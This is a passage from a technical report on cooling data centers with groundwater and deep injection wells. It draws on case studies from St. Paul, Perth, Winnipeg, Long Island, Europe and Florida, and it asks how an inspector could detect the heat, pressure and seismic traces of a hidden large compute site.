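The modellers adjusted the dispersivity until the results fitted, so these were not true forecasts. But they changed nothing else in the calibration, and the same values, 3.3 metres along the flow and 0.33 metres across it, worked for both the eight-day and the two-month injections. This is fairly good evidence that the heat equation and its usual inputs hold in real rock.

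The model was much less accurate at individual points. In the long cycles, its temperatures for the Ironton Sandstone were 20 to 40 degrees too high at one of the wells 14 metres away. Its temperatures for the silty layer between the sandstones were as much as 30 degrees too low. At the 30.5-metre well, the lower sandstone warmed considerably later in the model than in the ground.

Local errors in the model largely cancel out at a pumped well, which mixes water from every direction and depth, but not at a monitoring borehole, which samples one spot. A verifier could therefore trust such a model to estimate how much heat a known injection had left in the ground, but should be cautious about concluding from one cool borehole that there had been no injection. The errors arose even though the modellers had data from pumping tests, rock cores and several monitoring wells within 30 metres. A verifier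 would probably have much less data at a suspected site.

The tests provided little information about pressure because most of the pressure sensors failed soon after installation, some of them repeatedly. Only one worked during the first long cycle and none during the second, so the team had to measure water levels by other means from time to time.

### From two months to twenty years

Each long cycle injected about 92,000 cubic metres of water. With a temperature rise of 10 degrees, a 10 MW site would inject that much in four and a half days, and a 150 MW site in about seven hours. The first long cycle put in roughly 10 gigawatt-hours of heat, most of which the team then recovered. The smaller site would produce that much heat in six weeks and the larger one in three days.

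The tests were too short for warm water to cross from one well to the other. The earlier formula gives a breakthrough time of about 2.4 years for this doublet, or 1.7 years if the Ironton Sandstone is treated separately. Natural groundwater flow would have carried the heat only about 4 metres in a six-month cycle. The experiments therefore cannot confirm predictions for plumes that drift for decades. They also used only one injection well, so they could not show how the pressures of many wells add up.

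Slow clogging would also have been hard to notice. If each litre of injected water left 10 milligrams of mineral behind, a long cycle at St. Paul would have deposited less than a tonne in and around the storage well. At the same rate, a 10 MW site with a rise of 10 degrees and five injection wells would deposit about 15 tonnes a year in each well. Two months without clogging is therefore weak evidence that a well would stay clear for twenty years, even in the same rock.

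The layers above the aquifer might also behave differently over such a period. Walton and colleagues found from water levels that the layers above and below effectively separated the aquifer from its neighbours. But the layer above, the St. Lawrence Formation, is only about 7 metres thick, and conduction would carry heat through it in a year or two.

If the sandstone stayed 30 degrees above normal and the water above it stayed cool, about 9 MW of heat would flow up through each square kilometre. The upper aquifer could take up much of a 10 MW site's heat after a decade or so, once the warm zone had grown large enough. Water in the upper aquifer moves about six times as fast as in the sandstone, so it would spread the heat over a wider area and could carry it to wells that the sandstone does not supply.

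## Operating groundwater cooling systems, from Long Island to a Perth supercomputer

The wells at St. Paul carried several megawatts of heat, but for two months at most. Groundwater has cooled theatres, factories and office buildings for decades, although most of them release far less heat than a large data center. The closest match is a supercomputer in Perth, Western Australia, which has used an aquifer for cooling since November 2013.

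### The Pawsey supercomputer in Perth

The Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre runs computers for radio astronomy, climate research and other sciences. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, designed the centre's cooling system. Pumps lift water at 20.8°C from the Mullaloo aquifer through wells about 100 metres deep. The water absorbs heat in a heat exchanger and returns to the same aquifer slightly downstream. Science Network WA's *Using groundwater to cool a supercomputer* (2014) gives a temperature rise of 8 to 9 degrees, which fits the return temperature of about 30°C in CSIRO's *The science*.

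Groundwater at 21°C is too warm for many conventional air-conditioning systems. CSIRO could use it because supercomputer chips no longer needed chilled water. Newer servers tolerate much warmer coolant, so groundwater cooling can work in warm regions as well as cold ones.

Little of the cooling system is visible from outside. CSIRO lists low visual and noise impact and the absence of cooling towers among the method's advantages. The centre's cooling equipment is in an indoor plant room. The roof and facade carry solar panels rated at about 120 kW, which CSIRO installed to offset the electricity used by the pumps.

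CSIRO researchers simulated the system with heat loads of 0.5 and 2.5 MW. If the cooling water warms by 8 to 9 degrees, the larger load needs about 70 litres a second. The simulated plume spread through the Mullaloo aquifer and also warmed the Superficial Aquifer above it. An inspector could therefore find some of the heat without drilling to the depth of the injection wells.

At 2.5 MW, warm water reached the production wells after 2.7 to 4.3 years, depending on the pumping rate, the injection temperature and the assumed properties of the ground. The researchers also tested shielding, in which extra wells inject cool groundwater between the warm wells and the production wells. With shielding, the first warm water arrived earlier but the temperature then rose more slowly, so shielding helped only after about five years of pumping. Pawsey's description of the system includes separate wells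 for injecting cold water, so the builders appear to have adopted the idea.

Once warm water had come back, injecting hotter water maintained the cooling better than pumping faster, which also moves heat around the loop more quickly. A data center with heat-tolerant servers could raise the injection temperature further than Pawsey could in 2013.

The simulations included existing wells nearby. Up to ten of them warmed by at least 0.1 degrees, and the largest increase was 6 degrees. CSIRO's modellers considered these effects small, and they probably are for someone watering a garden, but they are large for a verifier. Six degrees is about two-thirds of the temperature rise of the injected water, and anyone who measured the temperature in that well would notice it.

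The Western Australian Department of Water approved the system after an independent assessment. CSIRO then sampled several wells every month and tested for microbes, organic contaminants and dissolved minerals. Grant Douglas, a senior CSIRO scientist, told Science Network WA in October 2014 that the aquifer's water quality had not changed significantly. That was less than a year after the pumps started, and the heat load had been very small.

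### How much heat Pawsey has put into the ground

CSIRO publicised how much water the system saved, which gives a way to estimate the heat. Shedding 1 MW for a year entirely by evaporation takes roughly 13,000 cubic metres of water. A cooling tower also needs some water to flush out salts, but it evaporates less because part of the heat leaves by warming the air. NVIDIA's figure for conventional towers, cited earlier, is about 10,000 cubic metres per megawatt.

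Before the system had run for long, CSIRO expected it to save 14.5 million litres of water in two years, or 7,250 cubic metres a year. CSIRO's *Cooling solution for supercomputer heralds new age in renewable energy* gives a figure of 38,500 cubic metres a year. I think the likeliest explanation is that the forecasts are for the two simulated loads, the smaller for 0.5 MW and the larger for 2.5 MW. Both would then work out at about 15,000 cubic metres per megawatt a year, a reasonable rate for a tower that also flushes out salts.

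By October 2014 the system had saved a little over 2,800 cubic metres of water. This took "just under a year" if the count began when the pumps started in November 2013. But CSIRO's *Groundwater Cooling Project* displayed a live counter that started on 1 January 2014, so the total may cover only about nine months. Allowing for both periods and a saving of 10,000 to 15,000 cubic metres per megawatt per year, the average load was 0.2 to 0.4 MW.

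That is enough for 200 to 400 H100-equivalents at 1 kW each. The smaller reference case is 25 to 50 times as large.

The load may have risen since. Pawsey's *Our green credentials* claims a saving of about 7 million litres every year, which would imply 0.5 to 0.7 MW. But 7 million litres is almost exactly half of CSIRO's two-year forecast, so Pawsey may have repeated the forecast instead of reporting a measurement. The figure is therefore weak evidence of a higher load.

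In late 2021 the centre installed the first stage of a new supercomputer, Setonix. At about that time its director, Mark Stickells, wrote in *Pawsey Supercomputing Centre prioritises green supercomputing* that the centre was still using the aquifer. He expected Setonix to compute 30 times as fast as the two machines it replaced while using only slightly more energy. According to Pawsey's *Annual Review 2025* (2025), Setonix became fully operational in 2022 and remains in service. In 2026 the centre's website still describes groundwater cooling in the present tense and says the system can grow with the hardware, so the cooling system is probably still running. Neither Stickells nor the website gives its heat load in megawatts.

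Breakthrough time is inversely proportional to the pumping rate if natural flow is slow and other conditions stay the same. At 0.2 to 0.4 MW, the simulated breakthrough time would therefore increase from 2.7 to 4.3 years to between 17 and 54 years. Even at a steady 0.5 MW, the warm water would not return before 2027. Thirteen years without trouble at Perth would therefore be consistent with the simulations, but would be little evidence of how the system would perform under a heavier load.

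At a 10 MW site with the same temperature rise and well spacing as Pawsey, warm water would reach the cool wells in 8 to 13 months, so the builder would have to put the warm and cool wells much farther apart.

The total heat is also small. If Pawsey had averaged 0.5 MW since the start, it would have put as much heat into the ground by now as a 10 MW site does in eight months, or a 150 MW site in 16 days.

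### Winnipeg, where the warm water came back

Winnipeg stands on the Carbonate Rock Aquifer, a layer of limestone and dolomite that many local businesses use for cooling. According to Susanto's *Assessment of geothermal energy extracted from upper carbonate aquifer*, people have drawn heat from the aquifer and put heat into it since the 1940s. The thermal history of the part of the city with the best-studied cooling systems began in 1965.

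Four closely spaced systems in Winnipeg pump groundwater for cooling and reinject it, and the production wells of all four have warmed. *Observed thermal pollution and post-development simulations of low-temperature geothermal systems in Winnipeg* bases this finding on measured aquifer temperatures and a numerical model. Breakthrough in Perth, by contrast, is still only a forecast.

The evidence for interference between neighbours is less direct. In the model, heat from the other systems affects three of the four. A thermometer in a production well measures only the combined effect of the owner's heat and the neighbours' heat. A modeller can calculate each contribution separately, but the result depends on how well the model represents the cracks in the rock.

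In *Groundwater and heat flow in southeastern Manitoba*, Ferguson found early breakthrough at most of the city's thermal installations, with the production well warming by a few degrees in the first few years. He concluded that current practice was unsustainable and that future development had to include plans to stop the warming.

His conclusion applies less strictly to a data center. An air-conditioning system that relies on cold groundwater loses much of its capacity if the supply warms by a few degrees. An operator whose servers tolerate warm coolant could accept several times as much warming if the groundwater started cold. But a data center would inject heat at the full rate all year, whereas buildings in Manitoba need little air conditioning in winter.

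Winnipeg also puts more heat into its aquifer than it takes out. Susanto mapped the city's wells, their permitted pumping and their estimated heat balance, and found that injection accounted for up to 80% of the estimated heat when users pumped as much as their permits allowed. The city's systems are therefore closer to one-way disposal than to seasonal storage, even though some provide heating.

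Susanto also used simple formulas to calculate breakthrough times, production temperatures and plume sizes. The results agreed well with recorded data and numerical analysis. This is mildly surprising in fractured rock and gives more reason to trust such formulas for a first estimate.

In her three-dimensional model of the southwestern part of the city, higher flow made the plume larger, and hotter injection made its centre hotter. Using all of a system's supply wells kept the incoming water cool. An operator can thus choose, to some extent, between a wide, mild plume and a small, hot one containing the same amount of heat.

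### Separating injected heat from the heat of buildings

Heat lost through the floors of buildings can warm the aquifer beneath a city, even if nobody has injected warm water. Ferguson reports that the groundwater under Winnipeg is several degrees warmer than in the surrounding countryside. Someone who measured only the temperature could easily mistake an old district for a cooling site.

Using a numerical model, Ferguson calculated that the buildings could have caused up to 5 degrees of warming, most of it in the first few decades after construction. Injected water caused about as much warming, but in a much shorter time.

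Buildings warm an aquifer more slowly than injection wells do because their heat has to conduct through the ground, while an injection well puts heat straight into the aquifer. By the formula given earlier, heat takes about 13 years to diffuse through 20 metres of ordinary ground, and a basement stays at nearly the same temperature for the life of the building. Conduction from buildings 20 metres above is therefore a poor explanation for a production well that warms by 3 degrees in three years.

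This test needs a series of measurements, because a single reading of 3 degrees above the rural temperature could result from thirty years of heated basements or three years of warm-water injection. If there is no temperature record, a modeller can reconstruct the background temperature from the site's history.

Abesser, Schincariol and colleagues, in *Case Studies of Geothermal System Response to Perturbations in Groundwater Flow*, did this for part of the University of Western Ontario campus. They started their model in 1942, when the site had few buildings, and used aerial photographs and building records to add basements, sewers, roads and car parks in 12 steps up to 2011. They set the basements at 20°C and the sewage pipes at 18.5°C. The calculated temperatures were within 0.3°C of those in the monitoring boreholes before the campus's ground heating and cooling system started.

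In their first attempt, the modellers treated the present buildings as if they had always been there, which made the upper 80 metres of ground warmer in the model than in reality. An analyst who made the same mistake around a suspected site could attribute recently injected heat to old buildings.

The good match came from a small site with monitoring wells and thermal properties measured in local rock. Errors would probably exceed 0.3 degrees in a city with less data. Still, a data center's plume would be 10 degrees or more above normal near its wells, twice the greatest warming from buildings that Ferguson calculated for Winnipeg.

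### Neighbours without wells

The campus system is a closed loop. Fluid circulates through sealed pipes in 90-metre boreholes and exchanges heat with the ground through the pipe walls, so the operator pumps no groundwater. Such systems make up as much as 85% of the world market for ground-source heat pumps, and Britain requires neither a permit nor registration for them. A closed loop might therefore seem to avoid the traces that groundwater wells leave.

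Their drawback is low capacity. The two campus boreholes together exchanged 46 megawatt-hours of heat a year, counting heat put in and heat taken out. A 10 MW data center releases 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, so at the same rate per borehole it would need about 3,800 boreholes. The campus system ran only every other week. If continuous use doubled the exchange, the data center would need half as many.

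Spaced 10 metres apart, 3,800 boreholes would occupy 0.38 square kilometres. The block of ground around them would warm by almost 4 degrees a year if the heat stayed inside it, and the operator would have to keep extending the field. Drilling them would be far more conspicuous than drilling ten water wells.

Interference was weak in the campus simulations. With a new field of 18 boreholes next to a building upstream, an existing design of similar size could exchange only 0.3% less energy. Packing 69 boreholes into a field at 5-metre spacing reduced the energy each borehole could exchange by 6.9%. Abesser and colleagues found that additional heat loads nearby caused losses of less than 1% to 8% across their three case studies in Canada and Britain.

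Those results come from models of modest systems, and over a year the Canadian one took out nearly as much heat as it put in. Winnipeg's one-way cooling had much more serious effects. Owners of balanced systems may have no reason to suspect a neighbour, but a user downstream of constant heat disposal would eventually see the supply temperature rise. Tracing the cause would depend on someone having recorded where the other wells were.

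### Long Island's warm-water wells

Long Island, New York, had large-scale warm-water injection before the Second World War. Leggette and Brashears (1938), in *Ground‐water for air‐conditioning on Long Island, New York*, describe theatres, restaurants and shops that had adopted groundwater air conditioning in the previous five years. The sand and gravel yielded water readily, and the equipment was cheap to install and run. Ice factories also used the cold water.

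The island was already short of groundwater. At its western end, pumping had pulled the water table below sea level across more than 40 square miles (about 100 square kilometres). In 1933 the state legislature required approval for any new well with a capacity above 100,000 gallons a day. The state commission that granted approvals then adopted a policy requiring owners to return water from new cooling wells to the ground. Owners drilled many recharge wells, known locally as diffusion wells, to return the warm water.

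A cooling well at the legal threshold was small by data-center standards. A flow of 100,000 gallons a day is 4.4 litres a second, which carries 0.18 MW of heat when warmed by 10 degrees. The 10 MW site would pump 55 times as much.

The larger reference case, a 150 MW data center, would pump 82 million gallons of groundwater a day at a temperature rise of 10 degrees, which is more than all of Brooklyn pumped at its peak. USGS puts the borough's highest annual pumping at about 75 million gallons a day, reached between the 1920s and early 1940s. In 1936 water levels were near or below sea level throughout Brooklyn, and the area of lowered water levels extended into Queens. The data center would not drain the aquifer in the same way, because it would return its water.

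After the public water supply stopped using Brooklyn's groundwater in 1947, industrial pumping settled at slightly less than 10 million gallons a day. If all of this water had been used for cooling and had warmed by 10°C, it would have carried up to 18 MW of heat. The actual heat load must have been lower, because industry also used water for other purposes and air conditioning is seasonal. Still, the borough's users together may have put several megawatts into the ground on a summer day, through many wells spread over a wide area.

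The authorities first acted because the water table was falling, and their remedy put the heat underground. A system that returned all its water from the start would not have caused that decline.

### Large seasonal systems in Europe

Much of the world's experience with groundwater cooling now comes from aquifer thermal energy storage. The Netherlands alone has more than 3,000 systems. The better-known large installations include those at Eindhoven University of Technology, Stockholm Arlanda airport and Oslo Gardermoen airport, with usually quoted capacities of about 20, 10 and 7 MW respectively. None of the three has a data center as its main load.

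These ratings largely settle whether wells can supply a 10 MW site, but not the whole case for one. Arlanda has 11 wells in an esker, a long ridge of gravel left by meltwater under a glacier, and the earlier estimate for 10 MW was ten. A well field of about that size can evidently move the necessary water in favourable gravel.

A seasonal system's rated capacity is a poor guide to how much heat the ground must absorb over a year, because the system reaches that capacity only during the hottest or coldest hours. If the Eindhoven wells took in heat at the full 20 MW for 1,500 hours each summer, a generous assumption for a northern climate, the average over the year would be 3.4 MW. Buildings would then draw most of that heat back out in winter.

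The table compares these systems with Pawsey and the two reference cases. The yearly figures for the European sites use the same assumption of 1,500 hours at full capacity. The ratings and well counts for those sites are approximate. The data-center rows use a temperature rise of 10 degrees.

| System | Peak load (MW) | Wells | Heat into the ground (GWh per year) | Yearly average (MW) | Heat taken out again |
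|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven University | 20 | 36 | 30 | 3.4 | Most, in winter |
| Stockholm Arlanda | 10 | 11 | 15 | 1.7 | Most, in winter |
| Oslo Gardermoen | 7 | 18 | 11 | 1.2 | Most, in winter |
| Pawsey, first year | Not published | Several | 2 to 4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | None |
| Pawsey, larger simulated load | 2.5 | Several | 22 | 2.5 | None |
| Smaller data center | 10 | 10 | 88 | 10 | None |
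| Larger data center | 150 | 144 | 1,310 | 150 | None |

Gardermoen has more wells than Arlanda but a smaller rating, which again shows how much capacity depends on the local ground. A verifier who knew only the number of wells could easily misjudge a site's capacity by a factor of two or more.

The largest continuous one-way load in this record is therefore Pawsey's, at a few tenths of a megawatt in its first year and perhaps 0.5 to 0.7 MW later. The smaller data center would need at least 14 times as much and the larger one more than 200 times. Factories that have cooled with groundwater for decades may have disposed of more heat without publishing their figures, so the largest load achieved is probably higher than the largest documented.

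Existing systems are also a poor guide to the physical limit, because few owners have had 10 MW of heat to get rid of at every hour of the year, and those who did could usually build cooling towers. Engineers could assemble a 10 MW system from the kinds of wells and pumps already working at Arlanda and Eindhoven. But they would have to rely on calculation to predict how the aquifer would behave after the first year, because the data center would have left 88 gigawatt-hours of heat in the ground, whereas an airport would have taken its heat back.

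## Deep injection wells and geothermal reinjection: volumes, earthquakes and ground uplift

Pawsey's aquifer has probably taken in less than 1 MW on average. Deep wells elsewhere take in far more water, though very few are used for cooling. Maliva, Guo and Missimer report in *Vertical migration of municipal wastewater in deep injection well systems, South Florida* that Florida's 126 deep disposal wells took in about 1.285 million cubic metres of liquid waste a day in 2002, or 15 cubic metres a second. Warmed by 10 degrees, that much water would carry 620 MW of heat, four times as much as a 150 MW data center produces. Few places have rock that accepts water so easily. Deep injection has also caused earthquakes, lifted the ground and sent fluid into shallower aquifers.

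### Adding water or recirculating it

A one-way system keeps adding outside water, such as river water or treated sewage. Water and rock compress only slightly, so in a completely sealed formation the average pressure would rise by:

Δp = V ÷ (β × n × A × b)

V is the injected volume, n is the porosity, A is the area of the formation and b is its thickness. β, the combined compressibility of the water and the pores, is typically around 10⁻⁴ per bar. A 150 MW one-way system that warms its water by 10 degrees injects 113 million cubic metres a year. In a formation 50 metres thick with a porosity of 0.25 and an area of 10,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Lebanon, this would raise the pressure by 9 bar a year. A 10 MW system would raise it by 0.6 bar a year.

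Real formations leak or extend farther, so those estimates are pessimistic. Even so, a sealed formation runs out of room for water long before it does for heat, because a year of heat from the 150 MW site would warm less than 4 square kilometres of the same rock. The site would also need 3.6 cubic metres of new water every second, as much as two million people use at home.

A balanced loop, such as a doublet, needs no outside water supply once it is running. Pressure rises around the injection wells and falls around the extraction wells, but the average stays the same.

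Since 1969, heating companies in the Paris Basin have drilled such loops, or doublets, into the Dogger limestone, mostly 1.5 to 2 kilometres down. About 50 are now in use. A typical doublet circulates 150 to 300 cubic metres an hour, which would carry 1.7 to 3.5 MW at a rise of 10 degrees. Together the 50 doublets move roughly 3 cubic metres a second, somewhat less than one 150 MW data center would need at that rise. Their long operation is good evidence that balanced circulation can continue for decades, but this flow comes from wells spread across a metropolitan region.

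The Geysers, a steam field in northern California, takes in outside water without filling up because its power stations draw steam from the rock and much of that water evaporates from their cooling towers. Two pipelines replace some of the loss with treated sewage, about 0.9 cubic metres a second in total. The reservoir pressure is so low that the water runs down the wells under its own weight. A formation already full of water would not accept it so readily.

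| System | Flow (m³ per second) | Heat at a 10-degree rise (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| One Paris Basin doublet | 0.04 to 0.08 | 1.7 to 3.5 |
| The Geysers, piped sewage | about 0.9 | about 37 |
| One Florida well, in a test | 0.82 | 34 |
| North District plant, Miami-Dade, busiest month | 2.3 | 96 |
| All deep disposal wells in Florida, 2002 | 14.9 | 620 |

### Why Florida's wells accept so much

The largest injection flows in Florida go into the Boulder Zone, a layer of fractured dolomite with few caves, about a kilometre below the Miami area. It is named for the pieces of broken rock that fall into the borehole during drilling. Meyer, in *Hydrogeology, Ground-Water Movement, and Subsurface Storage in the Floridan Aquifer System*, calls it perhaps one of the most permeable units in the world. Oil companies began injecting salty waste water into the Floridan aquifer system, which includes the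 Boulder Zone, in 1943. By 1984 cities and industry were injecting an estimated 4.9 cubic metres a second.

A single well in South Florida can take more than 75,000 cubic metres of water a day, enough to carry 36 MW of heat if the water is warmed by 10 degrees. In a test at a Collier County plant, engineers injected water at nearly that rate, and the pressure at the bottom of the well rose by only 0.32 bar. The same flow would need a pressure rise of about 3 bar in the 50-metre-thick productive gravel used as an example earlier.

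Transmissivity is hydraulic conductivity times thickness, which gives 2,500 square metres a day for that gravel. Meyer's highest value for the Boulder Zone converts to 2.3 million square metres a day. Maliva and colleagues give a value ten times higher than Meyer's, probably because of a unit-conversion error. The Collier County test implies a value closer to 30,000, so transmissivity at an ordinary well is much lower than Meyer's maximum, though still more than ten times that of the gravel.

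King and Decker (2018), in *Distribution of Effluent Injected Into the Boulder Zone of the Floridan Aquifer*, studied the North District sewage plant in Miami-Dade County, where four wells took in a combined monthly average of up to 2.3 cubic metres a second. The plant now has five more wells. According to Florida Public Notices, each new well is allowed to take up to 18.65 million gallons a day, so the five could accept a total of 4.1 cubic metres a second. That is more than a 150 MW data center would inject if it warmed the water by 10 degrees. The same data center would need 72 of the ordinary wells assumed earlier. A notice from Florida DEP, the state's environmental regulator, describes three more wells with the same maximum injection rate at the county's South District plant.

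*NRC Staff Testimony of Ann L. Miracle, Daniel O. Barnhurst* (Miracle, Barnhurst and colleagues, 2017) describes a proposal for two reactors at Turkey Point, near Miami, that would inject wastewater into deep wells but release nearly all their heat through cooling towers. The towers, supplied with treated sewage, would evaporate 28,800 gallons of water a minute, removing about 4,400 MW of heat. The remaining water, too concentrated to reuse, would go into the Boulder Zone with other plant waste at 12,461 gallons a minute. If this mixture were 10°C warmer than the rock, it would carry 33 MW, less than 1% of the heat.

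High permeability also does little to remove stored heat. Pressure varies little across the Boulder Zone, and Meyer estimates that its water moves inland at no more than about 17 metres a year on average. With his porosity of 0.3 and a thickness of 180 metres, water warmed by 10 degrees would carry away only about 1.2 MW for each kilometre of the zone's width. The heat from a large site would therefore build up there, as in most aquifers.

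Such permeability is rare at depth because the weight of the overlying rock squeezes pores shut and minerals cement the grains together. South Florida has it because groundwater dissolved openings in the limestone and dolomite, and later fracturing connected them. The flow is very uneven. In a USGS test well beside Alligator Alley, a highway across the Everglades, two of the 14 water-bearing layers supplied 66% of the flow. One of those two was only about 4 metres thick, so warm water could return early.

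### Deep water is usually too warm

Allowing for losses at two heat exchangers, Rubin servers need groundwater no warmer than 35°C and can return it at up to 45°C. Where the ground is 10°C near the surface and warms by 25 to 30 degrees per kilometre, groundwater reaches 35°C at a depth of about 830 to 1,000 metres. At 500 metres it is 22 to 25°C, so the servers can warm it by just over 20 degrees at most, compared with 30 or more near the surface. Water from the Dogger aquifer comes up at roughly 55 to 80°C, which is hot enough to heat flats in Paris but too hot to cool a data center without a powerful chiller.

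One-way injection still works in hot rock, but it can leave a cold zone where a verifier expects a warm one. If a data center warmed river water from 15 to 40°C and injected it into rock at 70°C, the rock around the well would cool, and a temperature log would show the drop. Oil companies create similar cold zones when they inject seawater. Masters and colleagues cite calculations for a good-quality reservoir in which the cold front moves about a quarter as fast as the injected water.

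Southeastern Florida is an exception because its groundwater gets colder with depth, down to about 900 metres. Kohout (1967) showed this in *Ground-Water Flow and the Geothermal Regime of the Floridian Plateau*, using temperature surveys from oil exploration wells. He proposed that cold seawater enters the deep rock from the Gulf of Mexico and the Florida Straits and flows inland. The Earth's heat would then warm it until it rose, mixed with fresher water and returned to the sea.

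Meyer gives a temperature of 10°C for the Boulder Zone at Fort Lauderdale, although rock at that depth in such a warm climate would normally be 45°C or more. A loop there could warm its water by 30 degrees, and at the flow rate in the Collier County test, one well would then carry about 100 MW. Two injection wells and a similar number of extraction wells could in principle circulate enough water for 150 MW. The advantage is smaller inland, where the coolest water at the test well beside Alligator Alley, 72 kilometres west of Fort Lauderdale, was 24.5°C. Near Punta Gorda, on the southwestern coast, Meyer gives about 43°C.

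### Effluent that came back up

Treated sewage is nearly fresh, so it is lighter than the water in the Boulder Zone, which is about as salty as the sea, and it tends to rise. Maliva and colleagues count 17 disposal sites in Florida where it has moved upward out of the injection zone. At eight of them, it reached aquifers legally protected as possible sources of drinking water. Most sites in southern Florida, including all 23 systems in the southwest, had no detectable leak.

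Injected fluid moved upward by very different amounts at two Florida sites. In Collier County, engineers drilled a second injection well 85 metres from one that had been running for about seven years and found almost no upward movement. At a Palm Beach County plant, sewage from wells that went into service in 1991 had risen about 200 metres by the middle of 1993, or about 80 metres a year.

Maliva and colleagues used a flow model to find out how leaky the rock must be. When they gave the confining layers a vertical conductivity of 10⁻⁷ centimetres a second, in line with small core samples, the modelled sewage hardly rose in 25 years. To match Palm Beach, they needed a value 10,000 times higher, which they attribute to fractures that show up in well logs but not in samples a few centimetres long. In another run, a 30-metre band of unbroken dolomite blocked the sewage, which fits several sites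 where it has risen partway and stopped. Anyone judging whether a deep formation would hold its heat should therefore look for fractures and not rely much on core samples.

King and Decker report that a test of two injection wells at the North District plant began in June 1997. Eleven months later, ammonium from the sewage had appeared in four monitoring wells. Those wells draw from depths of 430 to 461 metres, at least 340 metres above the top opening of either injection well. The salt content there did not fall noticeably until 22 months after the test began. Ammonium would show up first because the sewage contained up to 20 milligrams of it per litre and the natural water only 0.35. A mixture with 2% sewage would double the ammonium but barely change the salt.

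King and Decker could reproduce the trends by assuming that the sewage rose through a collapsed cave system near an injection well, moved sideways and then rose again through another opening to the northwest. They stress that other routes could explain the same measurements. Cunningham (2015), in *Seismic-sequence stratigraphy and geologic structure of the Floridan aquifer system*, considers a connection through faults plausible. In 2009, sewage also appeared in two wells in the aquifer above. King and Decker describe a leak inside a monitoring well that let water pass between the two levels.

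At the South District plant, where sewage injection began in March 1983, ammonia levels were elevated in monitoring wells about 300 metres above the injection depth, according to *Migration of injected wastewater with high levels of ammonia* (2021). The sewage is injected at about 28°C and was still distinctly warm after rising quickly through vertical openings, so heat can follow the same routes as the water when the flow is fast enough.

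A leak from a balanced cooling loop would be harder to detect this way. The loop would return the formation's own water, with the same salt and no added ammonium, so temperature would be the main trace. If leaked water 10°C warmer than normal made up 2% of a mixture, the mixture would be only 0.2°C above normal, even before the rock absorbed some of the heat. The leak would also rise more slowly, perhaps a third as fast as the one in Palm Beach, because seawater at 40°C is only about 0.9% less dense than at 10°C, compared with nearly 3% for freshwater sewage.

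Natural warm spots also complicate the search, as heated basements do in Winnipeg. Meyer describes wells 240 to 370 metres deep in Martin and St. Lucie Counties whose water is nearly 6 degrees warmer than the usual 27°C. He attributes this to deep seawater rising through sinkholes and fractures.

### How injection causes earthquakes

In 1961 the US Army drilled a waste well 3.7 kilometres deep at the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, a chemical weapons plant near Denver. The Army injected about 625,000 cubic metres of liquid between March 1962 and February 1966. Earthquakes began within weeks, in an area where people had rarely felt any. In 1965 the geologist David Evans found that the monthly number of earthquakes rose and fell with the monthly injection volume. Seismologists then located the earthquakes in a narrow zone around the well. The three largest, of about magnitude 5, came in 1967, more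 than a year after the Army stopped injecting.

That volume is what a 10 MW site with a 10-degree rise pumps in a month.

A fault stays locked as long as friction can resist the stress that pushes its two sides past each other. Injected water reduces that friction by pushing the sides apart. The fault slips when:

τ > f × (σ − p)

Here τ is the stress along the fault, σ is the stress pressing it shut, p is the pressure of the water in its pores, and f is the coefficient of friction, usually around 0.6. A fault with 500 bar pressing it shut and a water pressure of 300 bar can resist 0.6 × (500 − 300) = 120 bar of stress along it. If injection raises the water pressure by 10 bar, the fault can resist only 114 bar. A fault that already carried 115 bar would then slip, releasing energy that the Earth's crust had stored long before anyone drilled the well.

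Pressure spreads through fractured rock about a million times faster than heat. Pressure typically takes months to a few years to travel 10 kilometres, so earthquakes can start far from a well and continue after the pumps stop. At Denver, the pressure was still spreading in 1967.

Geophysicists tested the explanation at the Rangely oil field in western Colorado between 1969 and 1973 by raising and lowering the water pressure near a fault. Earthquakes became frequent when the pressure rose above a threshold close to the one the friction law had predicted, and nearly stopped near the wells when it fell below that threshold.

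Injection also caused earthquakes in Oklahoma, on a much larger scale than in Denver. Oil companies there pumped up huge amounts of salty water and injected it into the Arbuckle Group, a deep layer just above the ancient crystalline rock. Before 2009 the state typically had a couple of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more a year, but in 2015 it had about 900. The largest earthquake, of magnitude 5.8, struck near Pawnee in September 2016. The number of earthquakes fell sharply after regulators restricted disposal and low oil prices reduced production.

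Seismologists traced much of one Oklahoma earthquake swarm to four very active wells near Oklahoma City that together took in roughly 4 million barrels a month, or 0.24 cubic metres a second. A 10 MW data center would need about the same flow to carry away its heat if the water warmed by 10 °C. In their model, a pressure increase of only about 0.7 bar was enough to trigger earthquakes, some of them up to 35 kilometres from the wells. Nobody measured the pressures at the faults, so the link depends on the model, though the timing and spread of the earthquakes both fit it.

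### Why most wells cause no felt earthquakes

The United States has tens of thousands of waste-water disposal wells, and only a small fraction have caused earthquakes that people noticed. An earthquake of that size needs enough extra pressure to reach a fairly large fault that is close to slipping and oriented in the right direction. Many wells inject into layers with clay or shale below them, so little pressure reaches the stiffer rock where large faults lie. Permeable formations spread the water without much pressure. In South Florida, where a large well may add only a third of a bar, decades of injection have produced no known felt earthquakes.

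Injected volume alone is a poor guide to how large an earthquake will be. Arthur McGarr of the US Geological Survey proposed that the seismic moment, a measure of earthquake size, cannot exceed the injected volume multiplied by the stiffness of the rock. For the Denver well, this limit corresponds to magnitude 4.8, close to what happened. For one year of one-way cooling at a 10-degree rise, it is 5.5 for 10 MW and 6.3 for 150 MW. For one year of injection in Florida at the 2002 rate, it is 6.7, but no earthquake close to that size has occurred there. Earthquakes can also exceed the limit. At Pohang in South Korea, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake occurred in 2017 after a geothermal project had injected only about 13,000 cubic metres. The limit for that volume is about 3.7, but a fault there was evidently ready to slip.

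Geothermal reinjection has caused earthquakes even where it returned a field's own water. At Hellisheidi in Iceland, the operator began injecting roughly half a cubic metre of water a second into a new area in September 2011. Two earthquakes of about magnitude 4 followed in October. The geothermal field as a whole was losing fluid, but the pressure near the new wells had risen. The Geysers has thousands of small earthquakes a year and an occasional one near magnitude 5, partly because cold water shrinks the hot rock and loosens the fractures. A data center that warmed a cool formation would make the rock expand, so this cooling effect would not apply.

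### Ground uplift at In Salah

Extra pressure also makes a formation swell slightly, which can raise the surface. Satellites measure this movement with radar interferometry, or InSAR. A satellite sends radar waves to the same place on two passes, and an analyst compares the phase of the returning waves. If the ground has risen, the waves travel a slightly shorter distance, which shifts their phase. With many images, analysts can detect movements of a few millimetres a year on dry, open ground or on buildings. Crops and forests change too much between passes for most satellites to measure movement this precisely.

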